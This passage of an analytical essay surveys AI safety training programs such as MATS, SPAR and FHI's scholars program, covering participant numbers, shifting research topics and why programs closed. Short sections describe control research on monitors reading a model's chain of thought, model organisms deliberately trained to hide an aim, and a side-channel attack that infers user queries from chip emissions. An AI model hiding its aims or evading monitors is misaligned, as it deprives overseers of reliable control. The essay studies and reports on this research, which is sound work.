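The range implies an average of 100 to 125 people per program, and few programs are that large. Fairly generous guesses would be 360 people at MATS (three cohorts of 120), 600 at SPAR (two rounds of 300), and 150 fellows at Anthropic, or 1,110 in total. The other 17 programs would then have to average 52 to 82 people, compared with Pivotal's 38 in 2025. That is possible if most of them run two or three cohorts a year.

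Without SPAR, 18 programs would have to train between 83 and 111 people each, which seems too many. The estimate therefore probably includes part-time remote programs, in which case a few hundred of the 2,000 to 2,500 people are part-time. The lower end of the range looks more plausible, but settling it would require a list of the programs and their expected numbers.

### People who attend several programs

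Adding up the programs' participant totals double-counts anyone who goes from SPAR to MATS. The best evidence of how often people attend more than one program is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships. Clay collected their profiles by hand, mostly to see which other programs they had attended.

He found that 139 of the 647 people, or 21.5 percent, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship he studied and 72 had done one after it, so 13 had done both. The whole group therefore filled at least 799 places. At that rate, 100 places represent about 81 people.

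The overlap differed between programs.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |

The other three were PIBBSS, IAPS and Tarbell, with 64 profiles in total. ERA fellows were twice as likely to have done another fellowship after ERA as before it, and the reverse was true for MATS fellows. This fits the idea that ERA is an earlier step than MATS. However, only about one in seven MATS fellows listed an earlier fellowship. Thirteen people had been in both MATS and SPAR, nine in MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven in MATS and ARENA. Going from one program to the next, a path newcomers often hear about, seems to be much less common than arriving from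 a university or an ordinary job.

The real overlap is almost certainly larger. Clay could include only people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, and people are less likely to list a small remote program once they have done a more prestigious one. His 218 MATS profiles are about half of the 446 fellows in MATS's own total. People who left the field may also be less likely to mention a fellowship. The counts for small programs are unreliable too. Clay found nine links between GovAI and IAPS, both governance programs, but recorded only four IAPS fellows as having done any other fellowship. The sample also includes people outside technical research, since GovAI, IAPS and Talos prepare people for governance work and Tarbell prepares them for journalism.

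Clay's preliminary estimate that 80 percent of the alumni still work in AI safety deserves less confidence than his figures on overlap, because he used AI tools to extract the information and then judged each case without a formal definition of working in AI safety. He warned readers to treat the result as a rough indication. Several readers were surprised that it was so high, and one asked how many alumni were helping to build more powerful AI. Clay estimated that about 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside explicitly safety-focused teams.

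That is about three times the share of alumni who reported working on capabilities in MATS's 2024 survey. The two groups differ, and not everyone outside a safety team works on capabilities. But profiles include people who would not have answered a survey, so Clay's higher figure is a reason to doubt that the number working on capabilities is negligible.

### Participants and the size of the field

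In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that 400 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them in technical research. He estimated 1,100 for 2025, 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. He listed organisations, found more with an AI search tool, and estimated the staff of each from its website. For organisations that also did other work, he guessed what share of the staff worked on AI safety.

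Commenters disputed many of these numbers. A researcher at CHAI pointed out that the count includes only organisations that present themselves as working on safety, which leaves out many academics. He put CHAI's own technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 in the list, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. The list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, but a commenter from the centre thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI. McAleese therefore counted some people he should not have, but the academics he left out probably outnumber them. BlueDot's estimate of about 2,000 people is nearly twice McAleese's.

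The growth since 2022 is also uncertain. Non-technical work appears to have grown fivefold in three years, but organisations founded by 2022 account for nearly 300 of the 500 people in the newer list. Some of those organisations expanded, but the earlier estimate probably also missed some people. The technical estimates are more consistent, since McAleese's earlier model predicted 484 people for 2025 and he found 604. The technical total includes people who run the programs and the places that host them, such as 20 at MATS and 18 at Constellation.

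The programs are very large compared with the field itself. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS compared its cohort of about 60 with roughly 500 technical researchers, and worried that supporting too many mentors of one kind could change the direction of the whole field. Its summer 2026 cohort was a fifth the size of McAleese's 2025 count of technical researchers. The 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026 would be about twice as many as he counted in the entire field in 2025.

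In McAleese's models, technical staff grow by 21 percent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 percent. Applied to the 2025 totals, these rates would add about 126 technical and 150 non-technical posts in a year, or 276 in total. That would mean seven to nine research fellowship graduates for each new post, not counting vacancies left by departing staff.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that 80 percent of fellows stay in AI safety. If 1,600 of 2,000 graduates did so in a single year, the field McAleese measured would more than double. Part of the gap would disappear if the field is larger or growing faster than he thought. Some graduates will also be students who count as working on safety without holding a job, and others will enter another program and be counted again next year. The 80 percent comes mainly from earlier, smaller cohorts, whose members competed with far fewer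 people for jobs, so the share of 2026 graduates who find work in the field may be lower.

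## How the research topics changed

Programs this large can affect what the whole field works on. In 2015, participants in MIRI's summer program researched mathematical problems about idealised agents. In 2026, a MATS fellow was more likely to run experiments on language models, and could also apply to work on computer security, biosecurity or setting up an organisation. MATS made most of its move from theory to experiments between 2021 and 2024.

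### From theory to interpretability

MATS changed its name as its research changed. SERI MATS was still recruiting for summer 2023 as the "ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program". That name had suited the 2021 trial, which required no experiments. MATS soon added an ampersand and became "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", so theory no longer described all the work. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) still used that name in September 2025. By May 2026 MATS had adopted its current name, which leaves theory out.

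MATS described itself in a review of its summer 2023 cohort as mainly a program for prosaic alignment, which tries to make systems built with today's methods safe. It thought projects that often "touch reality" usually had the best chance of preventing a catastrophe. It also backed more speculative work, partly as a hedge and partly because such work might change how researchers see the problem. According to MATS, about a third of that summer's projects were evaluations or demonstrations of what models could do, and a fifth were in mechanistic interpretability. Others were in agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and "cyborgism", which uses language models to extend a researcher's own thinking.

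Six months later, interpretability was the program's main topic. MATS reported that 52 percent of the final presentations in winter 2023–24 were on interpretability, and 37 percent were specifically on mechanistic interpretability. The organisers gave interpretability the entire first day of a two-day symposium.

The maze experiments by Alex Turner's stream, which grew out of the winter 2022–23 cohort, are an example of this kind of work. The researchers studied a network that another group had trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, so the network might have learned to look for the cheese or to go to the corner. Fellows could therefore study a real case of the wrong-goal problem that Evan Hubinger and his co-authors had described in 2019. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity on a maze with the cheese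 (h₁) and on the same maze without it (h₀), and calculated the difference, v = h₁ − h₀. When they subtracted v from the activity of the running network, the mouse mostly behaved as if there were no cheese. Researchers later used the same method to change the tone or subject of a language model's writing, and called the added or subtracted quantity a steering vector.

MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability had taken too large a share of the winter cohort. It planned to support more work on evaluations, oversight and control, and to add mentors in AI governance.

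### The mix of topics by cohort

MATS later changed how it counted topics, so there are no comparable percentages of presentations for the cohorts after that. Its mentors are easier to compare. MATS itself sorted the winter 2024–25 mentors into tracks. For the two earliest cohorts in the table, it published the mentors' names, and the figures there are a rough sorting by each person's best-known work. The ranges allow for people such as Turner, who fit more than one category.

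| Cohort | Mentors | Interpretability | Agency | Governance | Evaluations, oversight, control and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 2–3 (13–20%) | 2–4 (13–27%) | none | 9–10 (60–67%) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 23 | 6–9 (26–39%) | 3–6 (13–26%) | none | 9–13 (39–57%) |
| Summer 2024 | 40 | – | – | at least 4 (10%) | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 38 | 7 (18%) | 6 (16%) | 6 (16%) | 19 (50%) |

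The governance figure for summer 2024 comes from MATS. "Agency" is MATS's term for research on how ideal agents behave, how they interact, and how some could be aligned with others. It includes agent foundations, cooperative AI and shard theory. Shard theory is Turner's idea that training builds a model's values out of many separate influences, each active in certain situations.

Interpretability rose and fell within 18 months, while governance grew from none of the mentors to about a sixth. The share working on agency may hardly have changed. Theory had shrunk from the whole program to a small part of it by summer 2023, and these figures show no sign of a further decline.

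MATS also counted the 77 fellows of winter 2024–25 by their mentor's track. Twenty-four (31 percent) had a mentor in oversight and control, 18 (23 percent) in interpretability, 17 (22 percent) in evaluations, 10 (13 percent) in agency and 8 (10 percent) in governance. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier counts of presentations, because a fellow with an evaluations mentor can still do interpretability work. But interpretability could have kept its 52 percent share only if about 22 of the 59 fellows with mentors in other tracks had worked on it, which is unlikely.

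### The topics of 2026

By 2026 MATS had merged interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control into one "empirical" track. The table sets the tracks beside their nearest equivalents.

| Winter 2024–25 | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability; evaluations; oversight and control | Empirical | Empirical |
| Agency | Theory | Theory |
| Governance and strategy | Policy and strategy; technical governance | Policy and governance; strategy and forecasting |
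| – | Compute infrastructure | Systems security |
| – | – | Biosecurity; founding and field-building |

The summer 2026 list comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026) and the autumn list from MATS. The newer lists are less useful for tracking research topics because someone on the empirical track could study almost anything about a trained model.

**Oversight and control.** Oversight research looks for ways to check the work of AI systems that may know more than the people checking it. Fellows in one 2026 control stream work on defences against an AI system that tampers with training data, and test whether a monitor can detect a model's bad intentions from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. ARENA also teaches control.

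**Model organisms** are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden aim. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies or mice to learn about other animals. In a typical project, a team trains a model to hide something, then tests whether an interpretability method can find it. Because the team knows what the model is hiding, it can tell whether the method works. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* describes a stream that covers model organisms but also looks for strange behaviour in models that nobody has trained to misbehave. Such behaviour is harder to find, but researchers learn more from it about the models people use.

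**Evaluations.** In a recent project on the program's research list, a fellow tested whether language models comply with US employment law when the situation gives them a reason not to.

**Security.** Security research aims to protect AI models and the computers they run on, and to help defend other systems. One MATS stream builds realistic tests of how well AI can defend against cyberattacks. In spring 2026, SPAR offered a project led by Gabriel Kulp of Oregon State University and RAND, a policy research organisation. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Kulp's team planned to measure the chips' radio signals, power use or sound to find out which experts were running, and then guess which words the model was producing. If this works, someone near a data centre could learn what its customers are asking without breaking into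 any software.

**Governance.** MATS lists the 2025 AI Agent Index among its fellows' research. The index compares what developers disclose about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations or effects on society.

A biosecurity fellow might study whether AI models give beginners useful help with dangerous biology. Fellows on the founding track work towards a new organisation or program, so they may not produce a paper.

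MATS's largest stream also includes model welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that people should consider. Anthropic's fellowship has broadened further and includes tracks whose projects do not have to be about safety.

### Why the topics changed

Open language models made experiments much cheaper. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released the larger GPT-J in June 2021. A beginner with an ordinary computer could then look inside a working language model. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, fellows in winter 2022–23, looked inside GPT models to study how they store words and found strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" that the models could not repeat. When asked to, the models gave an unrelated word, avoided the question or insulted the user. Companies that offer a model only through a website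 do not normally let outsiders examine how it stores words.

Open models were not enough on their own to change the research topics. GPT-2 had been available for two years when MATS began with a theoretical reading list. Programs also needed people who could teach the methods. The MLAB bootcamp, Neel Nanda's software for examining language models, and the first streams to use that software all appeared in 2022. Open models also cannot explain why interpretability became a smaller part of MATS after early 2024, since the models kept improving.

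Employers account for more of the later change. Redwood Research hired programmers straight from MLAB in 2022, and safety teams at companies wanted people who could run experiments. For winter 2023–24, MATS paid an outside company to test applicants' programming skills. Forty percent of accepted scholars had a perfect score, compared with 15 percent of applicants.

*MATS fellow selection* reports that in three cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 percent of the time. Among those admitted, however, the scores had almost no relationship to mentors' later ratings. Coding ability may still matter, because most applicants with low scores were not admitted, but the result suggests that MATS was selecting for more coding skill than its mentors needed.

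The same analysis found that control and oversight streams emphasised software engineering and soft skills, while interpretability streams put more weight on mathematics and research skills. Moving places from interpretability to control therefore also changes who gets into a program. Employers' needs fit the move towards control but do not explain interpretability's popularity in 2023, which ARENA's organisers attributed partly to its good teaching material.

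Fellows' mentors and potential employers have also become harder to separate. MATS says its seven mentors in summer 2022 came from organisations including OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), MIRI and EleutherAI. For summer 2025, it named ten organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not MIRI. Many fellows now learn the kind of research their mentor's employer does, and some later join that employer.

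Program staff, mentors and funders chose the topics most directly. For winter 2024–25, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and ended up with 12. These advisers rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10, and the typical applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more, then chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. The results differed greatly by topic.

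| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |

Advisers favouring their own subjects does not seem to explain the results. Six of the 12 worked on interpretability and six on control or on attacking models to find their weaknesses, with some doing both, yet control did twice as well as interpretability. Agency also did better than interpretability, although only one adviser worked on agent foundations. The result fits MATS's earlier decision to reduce interpretability, but the applicants in that field may also have been weaker, or the advisers may have agreed that it already had enough mentors.

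MATS at first kept its advisers anonymous so that they could be frank. One reader objected that statistics about the advisers' fields did not tell outsiders enough to judge whether to trust them. MATS then named 10 of the 12, including Nanda, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves.

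MATS acknowledged that the size of a cohort depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors. Funders also helped decide which projects continued. In winter 2023–24, 42 scholars asked the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for an extension and 30 succeeded, and MATS considered outside funding when it chose which scholars to keep. MATS did not publish the grants by topic, so it is unclear whether funders favored one kind of research or simply chose the stronger proposals.

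Before all of this, in December 2020, MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Most of that research was unpublished engineering work, for which the AIRCS workshops had been recruiting. MIRI kept a small agent foundations team, and an alumnus who answered the survey that MATS published in 2024 worked with that team on what the alumnus called "prosaic agent foundations". MIRI's change of direction meant fewer jobs for people trained in theory, but it did not immediately turn newcomers towards experiments, because MATS began a year later with a MIRI researcher as its only mentor. The change helps explain why no large theory program replaced MIRI's, but the growth of empirical research owed more to cheap models, available jobs and the choice of mentors.

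### Where theory continued

Little theoretical work remained at MATS, and what remained was demanding. One 2026 stream studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system. Its mentor, Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, says an applicant's fit is roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, so someone who scores 5 out of 10 on both is a better fit than someone who scores 9 on one and 1 on the other. ARC's stream also requires strong mathematics. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, told MATS that an earlier cohort had led to a researcher being hired to work on her agenda.

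Theory is hard to fit into a program that lasts ten or twelve weeks, because fellows, like participants in AI Safety Camp, need a result they can show to others. One MATS mentor looked at the posters from a 2025 cohort and thought a large majority described fairly shallow investigations. The mentor responded by choosing people who would be happy to think for the whole program without pressure to publish. An applicant with no technical background said they had struggled to find any mentor who offered time just to think about intelligence and develop a thesis.

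PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) was set up with such questions in mind. Its fellowship, which began in 2022, pairs people from subjects such as biology, physics, neuroscience and philosophy with alignment researchers, because these subjects' methods for studying complex, goal-directed behaviour may also apply to AI. The organisation changed its name to Principles of Intelligence in 2025.

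A project by Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who worked on it while affiliated with PIBBSS, shows how this kind of theory has changed since MIRI's summer program. Suppose a source of 0s and 1s is in one of two hidden states, A or B, which are equally likely and never change. It produces a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.3 in state B. After seeing a single 1, an ideal observer should believe that the state is A with probability

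0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

After a second 1, the probability rises to 0.9, and the chance that the next symbol is also a 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. An observer has to keep track of these beliefs to predict the sequence as well as possible. In 2024 Shai and his co-authors trained a small transformer on a more complicated source that switches among three hidden states. They could read the ideal observer's beliefs from the network's internal activity, although they had trained it only to predict the next symbol.

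MIRI's summer fellows had also asked what an ideal reasoner should believe, but they worked with proofs and had no trained network to compare their answers with. Shai's group used theory to predict what a network should contain and then looked for it. The experiment used a very small model and data from an artificial source, so it is not yet clear how much of the result carries over to large language models.

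Iliad focuses on the mathematics of alignment and has organised both conferences and training. cleverhack lists two Iliad programs, a fellowship and an "Intensive", with places starting in January 2027 and another fellowship intake in February. By late 2026, someone who wanted to do theory could still find a program, but it was usually a specialised one or a small part of a larger one.

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research offered a SPAR project that turned a question from embedded agency, one of MIRI's old subjects, into an experiment on what language models treat as their "self". He had noticed that models often identify more with the current conversation than with their weights, and he wanted a way to measure this and see whether longer training on extended tasks changes it.

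### Following the field or steering it

Programs mostly follow the field if mentors bring their interests with them. Mentors usually come from existing organisations, and several have changed direction while continuing to teach at MATS. In winter 2023–24, Nanda's trainees studied papers on the detailed workings of small networks. By 2026 he had adopted what he calls a pragmatic approach, which starts from the problems that need solving before artificial general intelligence arrives and uses whatever method works, including simply reading a model's chain of thought. Turner's stream still calls itself Team Shard, after shard theory, but its recent papers include work on making models forget dangerous knowledge more reliably and on how training can make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. MATS also added governance mentors when it saw a "growing consensus" that governance mattered.

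The opposite view is that programs influence the field by choosing whom to support. Mechanistic interpretability went from a fifth of projects to 37 percent of presentations between two consecutive cohorts. The interests of several hundred researchers are unlikely to have changed that much in six months, but 16 of the 23 mentors were new that winter, and Nanda had ten of the 63 scholars. A program can change its mix of topics quickly by admitting a few different people or giving one mentor more places.

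MATS also didn't select mentors in proportion to the number who applied in each track. In winter 2024–25, interpretability had the most mentor applicants, and proportional selection would have given it 10 or 11 mentors instead of seven. MATS partly made up the difference by giving each interpretability mentor 2.6 fellows on average, compared with 2.2 in oversight and control and 1.3 in governance.

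Programs can also help create research topics. MATS says it helped pioneer activation engineering, a family of methods that includes steering vectors, and one mentor called this work the biggest result of mentoring there. Turner might have developed the idea without MATS, but probably with fewer people working on it.

AI Safety Camp is a useful comparison because it does not choose its project leads mainly from established safety teams. Its published 2025 projects include a section on stopping or pausing AI, in which one team worked on expanding the campaign group PauseAI. MATS and the camp recruit from overlapping groups of newcomers, so the difference in topics probably depends more on who proposes the projects than on what newcomers want to study. According to MATS, about a quarter of its summer 2023 scholars had complete control over their research direction, a quarter chose from a list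 or received an assignment, and the rest were somewhere in between.

The evidence that programs steer research topics is strong for single cohorts and weaker for the field as a whole. MATS could reduce the amount of interpretability work from one winter to the next, but it could not have offered a control track before there were researchers working on control. Its choices matter much more if fellows stay with the topics they were given. MATS could check this by comparing each alumnus's first project with their work two or three years later, but its published surveys mainly record whether people stayed in AI safety and what kind of job they had.

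## Why some programs ended or changed form

Six of the programs described in earlier sections have stopped. Only the staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) have publicly explained what happened to theirs.

| Program | Last ran | Reason the organisers published |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI summer program | August 2019 | none |
| AIRCS workshops | early 2020 | none |
| Research Scholars Programme | last known call for applicants in August 2020 | Oxford's freeze on hiring |
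| ML Safety Scholars | summer 2022 | none |
| MLAB | August–September 2022 | none |
| REMIX | winter 2022–23 | none |

A program can end without an announcement because an organiser who skips a year has not cancelled it, and a few years later there may be nobody left who feels responsible for announcing its end.

### The pandemic and the MIRI programs

The pandemic is the obvious explanation for why the two programs that MIRI ran with CFAR stopped, though MIRI does not give this reason on its page about one of them, the AIRCS workshops. Both programs brought people from many places to live together in a house in Bodega Bay, which was impossible for most of 2020. MIRI says on the page that the most recent AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic, and that as of 2023 it was not actively planning more but might hold some in future.

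The pandemic could not have been the whole reason AIRCS had not resumed by 2023, because residential programs had been possible again since at least January 2022, when Redwood Research held its first bootcamp in Berkeley. MIRI's change of strategy better explains why the workshops never returned. They had recruited engineers for research that MIRI declared largely a failure in December 2020, and after that MIRI had little need to keep recruiting programmers.

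The summer program is harder to explain, because it taught agent foundations, which MIRI continued to work on. But MIRI relied on CFAR to run it, and CFAR was already short of money. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR held no fundraiser in 2018, after a controversy over how it had handled allegations against a member of its community. In April 2019 it needed $150,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to get through the next few months without major cuts. Its fundraiser that winter raised $225,552, just above the target but far below the $650,000 it had hoped for.

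In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a $375,000 exit grant, a final payment to an organisation that a funder has decided to stop supporting. It was meant to last about a year. CFAR's previous general grant from Open Philanthropy had been $1 million over two years, so it was losing a major funder before the pandemic closed its venue. That June CFAR announced a sabbatical, during which its staff would study and consider what to do next, perhaps online workshops or work for other organisations. By September it was trying out a coaching program. In October MIRI was considering leaving Berkeley for another part of the United States or Canada, and a CFAR instructor said CFAR mostly felt the same way.

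Any of these difficulties could have prevented a summer program in 2020. The pandemic was probably the deciding one, and CFAR's finances and MIRI's new direction made it unlikely that anyone would revive the program later.

### How the Future of Humanity Institute closed

FHI's Research Scholars Programme depended on its host more directly. The scholars were Oxford employees, so FHI could not appoint anyone without the Faculty of Philosophy. In August 2020, Rose Hadshar's *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like* announced that applications were open for a third cohort, with interviews planned for early October. According to the last version of FHI's page about the program, there would be another round in 2021, but its timetable was less certain than usual, partly because of the pandemic. That round does not seem to have taken place. In late 2020, according to Tom Ough's *Looking Back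 at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the university froze FHI's hiring, including that of new scholars.

FHI never published an end date for the program. A scholar who started just before the freeze would have finished a two-year contract around the end of 2022, more than a year before the institute closed. The freeze therefore ended the program, and the closure ruled out restarting it.

FHI had enough money. It began in 2005 with funding for three years and had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Anders Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's first researchers, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the faculty's history. Much of that money remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to process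 new hires and then stopped FHI from hiring at all. The faculty also froze FHI's fundraising.

FHI's staff wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and nonprofits, and start spending grants soon after winning them. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails, by one administrator's count, for the money to reach FHI's account. Jan Kulveit, who led an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, was offered funding to extend it worldwide. The university could not easily accept the grant, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion did not happen.

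The university had complaints too. Ough reports that FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filing risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a visitor, and the faculty was left paying for it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of the institute, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed and led the scholars program, resigned in August 2021. In a friendly but critical letter, he wrote that Bostrom, the director, delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thought this set FHI back by about a year.

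The scholars program may have added to the friction. In a LessWrong discussion, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, one commenter had heard that much of the trouble came from hiring many junior people for the program and for FHI's AI governance team. Another replied that this was misleading, or only a small part of the story. The claim is hearsay, but it fits Sandberg's explanation, quoted in the same discussion, which compared FHI to a fish that had grown too big for its hole in the coral reef of Oxford.

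The faculty's reasons for the freeze never became public, as the philosophy news site Daily Nous noted in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. Most of what outsiders know comes from people on FHI's side. Sandberg warned that his account was not unbiased, the faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and FHI's funder also funds Ough's magazine. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze was meant to throttle the institute. They may be right, but people in their position would be likely to believe this anyway. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional academic way, outlasted FHI in the same faculty, so the faculty's rules alone were not enough to close an institute.

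The freeze had caused most of the harm to FHI before its last crisis. The university occasionally allowed an appointment, but by June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had written in 1996, in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published it himself with an apology. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, forbade him to contact his colleagues, and refused to discuss the institute's future with anyone but its director. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

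To save the Future of Humanity Institute, senior staff considered appointing a chief executive to manage it while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. Many were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, and none of the plans succeeded. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the institute's closing statement, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

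Bostrom said the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had played no part in its decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. The stated reason is consistent with the faculty's inability to help FHI spend the large grant. The email cannot have started the decline, because the freeze began more than two years before it came out. But seven months without a director must have made a rescue harder.

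### The collapse of FTX

For a short time in 2022, programs seemed unlikely to run out of money. Sam Bankman-Fried was giving away his fortune from the FTX cryptocurrency exchange through the FTX Future Fund, and Ough describes people at FHI's building travelling to and from Bankman-Fried's base in the Bahamas that summer. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after it could not repay customers who tried to withdraw their deposits. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The Future Fund ended with the exchange, and organisations that had counted on its grants did not receive them.

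ML Safety Scholars is the clearest example of an entry program that ended because it lost its funding. Its money came from the fund's regranting program, which let selected individuals decide how to spend part of the budget. The 63 graduates alone were entitled to between $252,000 and $283,500 in stipends, depending on how many completed the optional project. In his report on the course, Woodside thanked the fund and wrote as if there would be another round. He wanted to open applications earlier, give each student a teaching assistant who checked in weekly, and perhaps raise the stipend slightly.

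The Center for AI Safety never explained why that round did not happen. The loss of the funder is the best explanation, although the evidence is mainly the timing. A new funder would also have had to pay for a lot of staff time, since Woodside spent at least 30 hours a week managing the course and his assistants graded every assignment.

Redwood Research also lost money, but the connection with its training programs is weaker. The Future Fund never paid the $6.6 million it had promised. Open Philanthropy had given Redwood about $20 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund another $1.27 million, so the unpaid grant was just under a quarter of what the three funders had committed. Redwood also went ahead with REMIX, most of which it had planned for December 2022 and January 2023, immediately after the collapse.

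Redwood has not said why it didn't hold either program again. The most likely reason is that its staff returned to research. The people who designed and taught MLAB were also Redwood's researchers and managers, and MLAB had already supplied the engineers Redwood wanted to hire. Redwood's research also moved from interpretability towards AI control, so another month of joint interpretability work would have been less useful to it. This explanation is inferred from what Redwood did afterwards.

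The collapse mainly left organisers with fewer places to apply for money. Before November 2022, a program that Open Philanthropy turned down could hope for money from a second very large funder, but afterwards the alternatives were much smaller. Newcomers still entered the field, and MATS, which Open Philanthropy was funding, nearly doubled in size that winter.

### What outlived the programs

Nearly all of what the programs produced outlasted them. ARENA built on MLAB's curriculum even though Redwood never released the exercises. The ML Safety Scholars courses were all online, and anyone could take them alone. The Center had written the main safety course separately and would have published it anyway. At least one graduate was planning a reading group on the subject at their university.

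Staff carried methods from one program to the next. Buck Shlegeris spoke at AIRCS workshops and interviewed candidates for MIRI, then designed MLAB, and has since advised MATS and mentored Astra fellows. MLAB took place at Constellation, which now runs the Astra Fellowship with several mentors from Redwood. Redwood therefore still trains newcomers, but Constellation handles admissions, housing and visas.

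Employers that had not paid for the training also benefited. In 2023 ARC Evals, the group that became METR, had three employees and two people on trial who had come through Redwood. One ARC Evals staff member, who was friendly with people at Redwood, called Redwood its largest single source of recruits. Counting only Redwood's own hires therefore understates MLAB's usefulness.

FHI's scholars started or helped run other programs while still being paid to learn. The FHI page lists eight programs and seminar series between 2019 and 2020, including a summer school on human-aligned AI and the institute's own summer fellowship. Some attracted independent funding. A few former scholars now supervise newcomers elsewhere. Fin Moorhouse, for example, worked at the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy, then joined the research group Forethought, and is now a mentor at MATS.

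FHI's permanent researchers have dispersed in a similar way. Two of the scholars worked with Owain Evans on a widely used test of whether language models give truthful answers. Evans has since founded Truthful AI, whose employees mentor fellows at Astra and Anthropic. Jan Leike, who also once worked at FHI, is a possible mentor in Anthropic's fellowship.

These programs did not leave good evidence of their effects, and nobody has a strong reason to trace the alumni of a program that will not run again. Woodside thought his graduates' later careers would be the real test of the course, so he planned to survey them again the following spring, but the Center does not appear to have published any results.

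### Programs that became organisations

FHI's AI governance team and its scholars program faced the same faculty and the same freeze. The governance team, which began in 2017 and grew into the institute's largest group, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which has since run its own fellowships, while the scholars program stayed at Oxford and ended.

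The scholars program could not have left as easily as GovAI, which had a clear subject and a leader, Allan Dafoe, who could take his team with him. Scholars came partly for an Oxford post and the chance to talk to FHI's researchers, and a separate charity could not have offered either.

MATS and BlueDot Impact also grew out of university groups into organisations with paid staff. So did the European Summer Program on Rationality, a CFAR program that became a separate organisation under Kulveit in 2019, the year before CFAR's other workshops stopped. The timing was lucky, since nobody involved could have foreseen the pandemic.

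Whether a program ended or adapted probably depended mainly on whether training was anyone's main job. MIRI, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety each had another main purpose, and could end their programs without threatening it. When the field moved from theory to experiments, MATS found new mentors, because without fellows it would have had no reason to exist. BlueDot likewise split up Ngo's course and rewrote it. The same incentive may lead paid staff to keep running a program that is no longer useful, while researchers who would rather be doing research will drop it.

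Some programs have survived in ways other than becoming independent. The CHAI internship has run inside a university since 2017, with outside money for stipends and a changing group of students and postdocs as mentors. AI Safety Camp has lasted by being cheap. A former participant, commenting on its 2024 appeal for funds, thought it had less impact than MATS but was worth continuing because, by their guess, it cost about 50 times less. Its tenth edition ran on slightly less money than MATS's grants for a single fellow in 2022. A program this cheap can survive a refusal from a large funder, as long as its organisers are willing to work for very little.

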